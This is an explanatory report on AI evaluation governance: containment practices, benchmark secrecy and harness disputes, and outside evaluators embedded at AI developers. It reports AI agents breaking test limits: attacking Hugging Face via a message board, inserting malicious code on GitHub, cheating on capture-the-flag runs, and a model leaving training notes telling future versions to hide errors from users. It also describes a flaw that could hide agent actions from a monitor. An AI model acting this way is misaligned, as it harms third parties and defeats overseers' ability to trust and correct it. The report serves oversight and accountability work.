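On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. These practices are the closest thing so far to a shared standard for containing a model during a test.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. The word "implicit" matters in cases like Irregular's, where the prompt did not say which systems were off limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition leaves out actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions. There is also a category for near-misses, which might include a sandbox left online by mistake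 that no model exploited. If evaluators reported these, others could correct the same mistake before it harmed anyone.

Much of the advice resembles Anthropic's, but the agencies are more flexible about internet access. They recommend a strict list of permitted network destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also plant canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not, and test their monitors and shutdown mechanisms before restarting agents after an incident. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a test begins, so the engineers who built the environment would no longer be solely responsible for approving it.

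These practices are voluntary, and they offer little to the companies that a model attacks. In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is written for organisations that train, evaluate or deploy agents. Mitiga has an interest in this argument because it sells security to potential victims, but the gap is real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves and learned of them from Anthropic.

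Contracts could require developers and evaluators to notify each other promptly of incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop that identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. The workshop took place in May, two months before the first of these disclosures.

### What a test loses offline

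Cutting off the internet makes a cyber test safer but can also make it less informative. Real attackers look up documentation, download tools and use online services. Irregular argues that some scenarios lose their purpose without controlled internet access. If a model does badly offline but would do well online, the developer may underestimate the danger and release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

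How much an evaluator loses by using a sandbox depends on the test. To test whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software, the evaluator can put the software in the sandbox and lose very little. A campaign that involves researching a company, registering accounts and deceiving its staff is much harder to simulate convincingly offline, but those activities could also do the most damage if the model targeted a real company.

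UK AISI had given its models internet access mainly so that they could download tools. An evaluator can often provide these by copying a large collection of software into the test network beforehand. If the model needs a tool that wasn't included, the evaluator could pause the run, add the tool and continue, although this would take staff time and give the model a little help.

A list of permitted websites is a reasonable compromise, but it also has to restrict what the model can do on each site. GitHub, for example, is an obvious place to download hacking tools, but Mythos 5 also tried to insert malicious code into someone's project there. A gateway that allowed downloads but blocked logins, uploads and messages would have preserved most of the realism that UK AISI wanted and prevented the worst of what happened.

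Live monitoring also affects the results. If a monitor ends a run after 12 hours, nobody knows whether the model would have found the flag by permitted means, so the run is as hard to score as those in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Evaluators should at least report how many runs their monitors ended and how they scored them.

For most tests, these drawbacks are worth accepting. If an offline score is somewhat too low, the evaluator can supplement it with other evidence and explain its limits in the report. But a model with open internet access could break into the database of a company that never agreed to take part in the test. Such access is easiest to defend when a release decision depends on a capability that the evaluator cannot measure offline and someone who can stop the run is watching it.

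## Who decides which models run on a benchmark

Every question sent to a closed model reaches the developer's servers, so a benchmark owner has to protect private questions from the developer as well as from thieves. The owner therefore has to decide which developers to trust, which harness to use and which scores to publish.

### How secret questions leak

Open models avoid the problem because the benchmark's owner can download the weights and run the test on a machine with no internet connection. With a closed model, the owner keeps the correct answers, but the developer could still pay experts to solve the questions and then train on the solutions. Interactive tests expose even more because the developer's servers receive every screen shown to the model.

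Benchmark owners can run the test themselves instead of handing over the questions, and can keep some questions away from all closed models. They can also ask the developer to agree to a no-training term, which lets it store the questions but not train on them, or a no-retention term, which requires it to delete them once the model has replied. No-retention is the stronger promise because nobody can later add the deleted questions to a training set by accident. However, owners cannot inspect the developer's servers to check that it keeps either promise.

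Limiting the number of runs also helps, even if the developer never sees a question. A developer that tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score has slightly fitted the model to the benchmark.

### ARC Prize's rules

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, publishes unusually detailed testing rules. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks test reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles and games that people can solve without special knowledge. In its testing policy, ARC Prize divides the tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test closed models through their APIs. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private set, which the foundation uses to rank entries in its prize competition. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

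ARC Prize requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider it tests. It also leaves web search off, since a model could leak a task by typing it into a search engine. It calls the task set semi-private because it still expects some leakage over time. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

Another precaution is to watch the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a gap that narrows over time may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when models become good enough to solve nearly everything, so it is least reliable as a sign of leaks for the best models.

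ARC Prize chooses which models to test at its own discretion. It requires a commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with that much business has to make its model useful in general rather than tune it to one benchmark. This reasoning is only partly convincing, because a large company can also advertise a record score. The rule still reduces the number of companies that receive the questions.

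AI companies are among ARC Prize's donors. The foundation names all its donors and says they have no influence over its tests and no access to private tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a company, such as shares or a pending job, stay out of decisions about it. Three outside academics review the policy, but not each result.

Each verified score comes from a single run, which limits exposure of the tasks but makes the score less precise. If a model's true success rate is 90%, its score on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a one-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

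The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. Yet the cheapest of twelve results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize warns that its criteria can change and that older results may not meet them, so it may have made an exception or adopted the current cap later. If it made an exception, it should explain why, since the cap keeps other systems off the leaderboard.

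ARC Prize sometimes tests a model before release. It publishes the result within 30 days of the release, and no sponsor can delay it further. The deadline doesn't apply if the developer never releases the model, so a developer could in principle test a version and drop it without the result being published. ARC Prize discourages this by telling developers not to use its tests to improve their models step by step.

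Teams that do not meet the criteria can post unverified scores on a community leaderboard, and ARC Prize verifies a few exceptional ones. To be verified, a team must publish its full solution and package it so that ARC Prize can start it with one click and the run finishes within 12 hours. Staff check the code for anything that logs tasks or calls an unknown API, then run it on the semi-private set. They accept the score only if it is close to the score on the public tasks, within 3 percentage points for ARC-AGI-2. A system that had memorised the public tasks would usually fail this check. If ARC Prize finds that someone has manipulated a result, it can remove the result, announce the manipulation publicly and permanently ban whoever was responsible.

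### When the developer keeps the questions

In June 2026, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days, and ARC Prize would not expose its private tasks on those terms.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a safety reason for the requirement: some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can see it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

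These precautions make it unlikely that private test questions would end up in training data. But ARC Prize cannot make a leaked question secret again, so its refusal was also reasonable, though it left one of the strongest models then available without a verified score.

The two organisations seem to have found a solution. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* included ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores for Fable 5, and scores on all three benchmarks for its successor Fable 5.2. The terms they agreed are unclear. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers' "own internal business applications", which do not obviously include a public benchmark.

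Anthropic also plans to let some organisations keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that they control. It designed this option for customers with privacy or regulatory obligations, but benchmark owners could benefit too. They would keep control of the stored questions, and Anthropic could still look for misuse.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, created FrontierMath to test models on difficult, original mathematics problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it was to receive only the problems. Epoch can test any developer's model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

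When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the partnership. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing that December that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch then disclosed the partnership, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until critics raised the issue. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch acknowledges that it should have told them more, and that its contract allowed it to say that the sponsor was an AI company.

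Epoch defends OpenAI's involvement by saying that good problems are expensive to develop and that OpenAI provided the money and technical expertise. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. It added that AI companies themselves benefit from having a test their models have never seen. OpenAI's side denied training on FrontierMath or using it to guide the development of o1 or o3.

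Critics answered that a promise not to train on the problems still allows other uses. A commenter quoted in *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asked whether OpenAI could have used the problems to check a process reward model, which scores the steps in another model's reasoning. More simply, a developer could gain an advantage without breaking the promise by training ten versions of a model on other material and keeping the one that did best on FrontierMath.

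The complaint about disclosure is well founded, since Epoch accepts much of it. The suspicion that OpenAI misused the problems is unproven, but Epoch could not rule it out, because the 50-problem set did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Even now, that set can detect only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between those problems and the rest could easily be due to chance.

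The arrangement also treats competitors unequally, because only OpenAI can study the commissioned problems and most of their solutions in advance. In 2026, Our World in Data still attached a note to its FrontierMath data about OpenAI's exclusive access.

### Chatbot Arena and unreleased models

Chatbot Arena has no secret questions to protect. Visitors type whatever they like, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into ratings, on a scale where the chance that model A beats model B is:

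*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Here *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51.4% of the time.

Developers could also enter unreleased models under codenames. The operators gave the developer the results, but the public leaderboard showed a score only after the model's release.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) argued that this favoured a few large companies. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. A company could try many versions, publish the best score and never mention the others. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. That matters because a developer can train on the prompts its models receive. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which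 competes with these companies.

The operators disputed parts of the analysis. They argued that any developer could submit more versions, so those that submitted fewer were not treated unfairly. They also saw little point in publishing scores for models the public could not try.

How much a company gains depends on whether the operators keep the votes cast before the release. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average, by luck. This error disappears if the operators rate the released model only on new votes, but fades slowly if they keep the old ones. Ten points is a tiny difference in quality, but it can decide first place when the leading models are close. Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's advantage would be genuine.

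The operators had already promised to tighten their policies earlier that month, after Meta promoted the score of an experimental Llama 4 model that was tuned to please voters and differed from the version it released. After the paper appeared, they said they would also change how they choose which models visitors see. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. Even without those rules, a benchmark's owner could publish how many versions each developer had tried, so readers would know how much to discount the winner's score.

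| | ARC Prize, semi-private set | FrontierMath, commissioned problems | Chatbot Arena in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Fixed and private | Fixed and private | Written by visitors |
| What developers can see | The tasks, while their model is taking the test | OpenAI has the problems and most solutions; others see problems only when Epoch tests their models | The prompts sent to their own models |
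| Main protection | No-retention agreements and new versions of the benchmark | A verbal no-training agreement and 50 solutions withheld from OpenAI | A constant supply of new prompts |
| Main weakness | ARC Prize cannot check that developers delete the tasks | One competitor can study the test | Developers can try many versions in private |

### Why the harness needs approval too

The harness can affect a score as much as the model does, as a dispute over ARC-AGI-3 illustrates. This benchmark puts a model into a simple game without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

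score = (human actions / model actions)²

The maximum score is 100%. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, so forgetting what it has learned and exploring again lowers its score sharply.

ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026 with one plain harness for every model, because it wanted to measure the model's own ability and not the ingenuity of engineers who might build a harness for particular games. A test with Duke University supported this choice. Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

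In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the plain harness distorted the results. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

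OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of the original length.

Chollet partly agreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general-purpose API settings available to all users and not developed for the benchmark, but still ruled out harnesses built to solve it. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

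ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing a long conversation, which for Astra were preserved reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost, to the nearest $1,000 | Adapter cost, to the nearest $1,000 |
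|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter because it could reuse earlier work.

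The Standard score allows models to be compared under the same conditions, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer could get from Astra. Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8% are the scores to compare when judging whether Astra improved on Sol, because both come from a standard setup. Many news reports compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9% adapter score. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this.

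Even the organisations involved have not always stated which harness was used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the quotation omits that Astra was using the adapter. ARC Prize's results table lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column without naming a harness. ARC Prize has promised in its policy to label each result clearly, so the table should name the harness for each score.

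### What OpenAI recommends

OpenAI's playbook, published in May, two months before the dispute, advises evaluators to choose a harness based on the claim they want to make. To compare models, OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have. A test of safeguards should be as strong as the attack it represents. By these rules, ARC Prize was right to keep its Standard harness for comparisons and to add another to measure Astra's best performance.

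The token budget is also part of the test setup. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do. Anyone using the smaller budget's results to decide on a release might have underestimated the danger.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding harness, and gave METR a guide to using it. This makes sense for OpenAI's models, because customers use them in Codex. But OpenAI also suggests the open-source version, Codex CLI, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. A competitor whose model was trained with other tools could object, much as OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's harness.

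The benchmark owner should choose the harnesses before seeing the scores and give every developer the same chance to propose general-purpose settings. The owner also has to check how those settings affect the handling of the benchmark questions. For example, OpenAI's API can preserve reasoning between requests if the harness includes the previous response's ID, which suggests that OpenAI's servers keep some data from the earlier request. An owner with a no-retention agreement would need to know what data they keep and for how long.

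### Which model answered

Some evaluators of Fable 5 also had trouble telling which model had answered. Anthropic's classifiers blocked certain prompts before they reached Fable 5. Through the API, the evaluator received a refusal and could retry the prompt on the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, Opus 4.8 answered automatically. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who read only the answers could miss it.

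Vals AI, which tests models on public and private benchmarks, published scores calculated both ways. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The higher score includes work by another model, and the lower one treats blocked questions as if Fable 5 could not answer them. Neither measures Fable 5's own scientific knowledge, so an evaluator should also report how many questions Fable 5 answered itself and how well it did on those.

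A model may also change while its name stays the same. Evaluators can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed, dated version where the developer offers one. ARC Prize's results include a few dated names, such as "GPT-5.6 Luna 2026-07-30". But the developer can still change the safeguards around a dated version by adjusting its classifiers at any time. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring for changes in an API's behaviour, and want audit findings to lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold.

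A provider with overloaded servers could also send some requests to a smaller or compressed model without changing the model name in the reply. Several companies may host the same open model with different settings. If an open model's creator has no API, ARC Prize uses another public provider, so the score partly depends on that provider.

One way to detect such changes is to run a fixed set of public questions before, during and after the test. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 100 questions correctly. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so a fall to 65% would be strong evidence that something had changed, while a fall to 78% could easily be chance. Comparing log-probabilities would make the check more sensitive, although small differences between machines can alter them too. Public questions are good enough for this check, and using them avoids exposing the private ones.

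Technical faults can also make a model look weak. ARC Prize finds that timeouts are more common at higher reasoning levels, and if it cannot complete a level reliably, it may leave that level out and explain why. But according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, any answers a model did not produce counted as incorrect. If six of 120 tasks failed because of the connection, this could lower the score by up to 5 percentage points. It would be fairer to retry failed connections, but not wrong answers, and to report how many connections failed.

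Rate limits and short access periods can also leave a test incomplete. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an ARC-AGI-3 score at only one reasoning level because the testing window was short. The model might have scored higher at another level.

### The record of a run

ARC Prize publishes its model configurations, along with outputs, times and costs for public tasks. For ARC-AGI-3 it also publishes replays of the model's moves. The disclosures that OpenAI's playbook asks for, and the problems above, suggest that the record of each run should contain:

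- the claim that the test was meant to support;
- the exact model version, the company hosting it, the dates of the test, the reasoning level and the token limit;
- the safeguards in place, the number of refusals and any answers that came from another model;
- the harness version, prompts, tools and memory settings, and who approved them;
- the set of questions and the terms on which the developer received them;
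- the number of runs and retries, and how many other versions the developer had tried on the benchmark;
- the tokens, time and money spent;
- timeouts, rate limits and unfinished tasks, and how the evaluator scored them;
- the results of checks for cheating, leaked questions, faulty tasks and changes in the model, and any corrections to the score.

The full logs will contain private questions, so the owner has to guard them as carefully as the benchmark itself and remove the questions before publishing the record.

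## Evaluators working inside the developer

Some outside assessors have begun working inside AI developers as embedded evaluators, with access to some internal systems and staff. They aim to learn things that even a perfect record of a benchmark run can't show, such as what the developer rewarded during training, how its staff use the model before release, and how many alarms its monitors raised in the past month. The terms of this work were still in dispute in December 2026.

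### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI suggested the question of whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they finished on 16 August after six days in all.

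The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and METR noted that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised. It found 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

METR then checked whether anything important was still missing. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. METR could do this check only because it had two sets of records to compare. An evaluator who receives only a set of transcripts has to trust that whoever compiled it included everything important.

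METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, one person reading 400 tokens a minute would need about 50 years of full-time work to read them all. METR therefore used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI switched off the cyber classifiers that had been interfering with the analysis, raised METR's rate limit tenfold to 400 million tokens a minute, and provided free credits. METR used about $400,000 of these credits and took no other payment.

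Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule it out. METR also found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could make the agent's conduct look more innocent than it was.

METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. METR also could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems, although OpenAI provided additional datasets when asked. The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate.

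These limits affected the findings. METR spoke to nine researchers in some depth, and one pointed out that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why so many agents followed requests from strangers on the message board. An outsider with only API access would not have gotten this lead, but METR could not pursue it because training was out of scope.

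METR did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and says this influenced some of its decisions while drafting and redacting the report. It stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell whether those decisions softened the text.

### What an insider can check

An API lets an evaluator test the trained model, while one working inside the developer may be able to read the training records. Much of the current concern is about reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator using an API might catch the finished model concealing a mistake, but would need the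 attempts, the rewards and several checkpoints from during training to learn whether training had rewarded concealment.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on developers to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to find out what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. METR would prefer independent researchers to do this work or at least review it.

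Monitoring systems are also well suited to evaluation from the inside. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found flaws including an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. An outside evaluator would have had to guess how the monitor worked before looking for such a flaw. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

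Evaluators find it harder to establish what models do when a company's own staff use them. Suppose employees run a million agent sessions, and an evaluator reads 3,000 at random without finding any sabotage. By the formula given earlier for failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 sessions. Reading the sessions that the company's monitors flagged is much more efficient, but it misses whatever the monitors missed. The evaluator therefore needs both the flagged records and the freedom to search the rest with its own methods.

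An embedded evaluator can also check whether a company keeps its promises. For example, a developer might publicly commit to testing every new model before its staff use it. An evaluator with access to internal records can compare the test dates with the date staff first used the model. If staff used it before it was tested, employees may be able to explain why. This may be the most valuable use of embedding, since a company has little reason to publish evidence that it broke its own rules.

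### The September pledges

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. According to thezvi, Anthropic pledged to have independent embedded evaluators with "employee-level access", and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Altman's commitment as "employee-like access".

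Both phrases leave a lot to negotiate because employees do not all have the same access. A lawyer may not be able to open the training code, for example, and an engineer may never see the incident reports. Mother Jones quotes a version from METR that is more useful because it at least specifies which kind of employee to compare with. METR wrote in October that evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

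### What Anthropic has set up

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

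METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any veto over them. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may tell the public what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material.

These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

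Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

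SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. This is a little surprising, since SecureBio's rules bar developers from suppressing unfavourable findings, which a requirement for approval could allow. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

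METR has already produced some results, although not all of them depend on the new terms. On 20 October and 5 November, it published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. A METR employee had also spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring in a project published in March, well before the pledge. Anthropic had therefore tried this kind of relationship before promising a deeper one, which probably made the promise easier to keep.

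It is less clear how far other developers will follow. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, but an outside assessment does not have to happen inside the company. Google and Meta shared internal models and non-public information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report. Google DeepMind has also worked on protecting evaluators' tests from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in one such arrangement. This helps a benchmark owner keep its questions private but does not reveal how Google trains or uses its models.

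### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge in the announcement. The table is based on thezvi's quotations and summaries of the companies' announcements, with some details from UA.News and Infobae.

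| Evaluator | What it will assess | Duration | Main access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
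| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A first phase; a broader test of monitoring may follow | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run | Its findings, under OpenAI's general statement that the evaluators may publish |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after the main stage of training | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, and researchers | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
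| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Continuing work with OpenAI's researchers | Models and training runs, examined with Goodfire's own software | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

The four do quite different jobs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but people outside OpenAI should not count it as a check on the company. There is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, though, since The Information reportedly found that Goodfire had turned down an OpenAI offer worth more than $5 billion.

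METR can set its own priorities within the selected run and change its searches and experiments as it learns. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. If the largest run shows little misalignment, METR will have learned little about the others.

Apollo has the most ambitious task. It is to assess four claims:

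1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not draw out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Each claim needs different evidence. To check the first, Apollo needs the tasks and rewards used in training. Tests of the finished model can help check the second, but checking the third requires logs of what OpenAI's own staff and agents did. For the fourth, Apollo has to find out whether the monitors would catch reasoning that a model was trying to disguise.

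All four claims are hard to confirm because each is at least partly a claim that something does not happen. Apollo could refute the first by finding one training task that rewarded deception, but could not prove it by examining hundreds of harmless ones. Its conclusions can therefore cover only the part of the training it was allowed to see.

### Redaction and attestation

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusion and the reader's ability to judge it. This is an improvement on the summer's monitoring pilot, in which OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

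No Apollo report has yet tested the terms, but METR's Hugging Face report gives an idea of what information readers can lose through a redaction. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a "highly-persistent internal model", which OpenAI said it had never intended for production. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used this model. Readers therefore know which model was mostly responsible but have only part of the background that might help to explain its behaviour. METR marked the redaction in the text and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

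Evidence can also become much weaker when it is paraphrased rather than quoted. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. A paraphrase is usually enough to show what an agent planned, but not enough for another researcher to judge whether the agent knew it was doing wrong.

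Attestation applies to what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team kept a training task after noticing that it rewarded models for hiding failures. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from training records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

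The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. It also prevents OpenAI from suppressing a subject without readers knowing. But the report would describe a refusal in the same words whether the engineer was wrong or OpenAI preferred not to confirm something embarrassing. Apollo's access to written records therefore matters even more than its access to staff.

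That access has limits. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, although UA.News reports that the company has agreed not to withhold data merely for being unfavourable. Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest candidates. The work takes place on OpenAI's computers, and there must be a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

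### Employee-level access or an agreed scope

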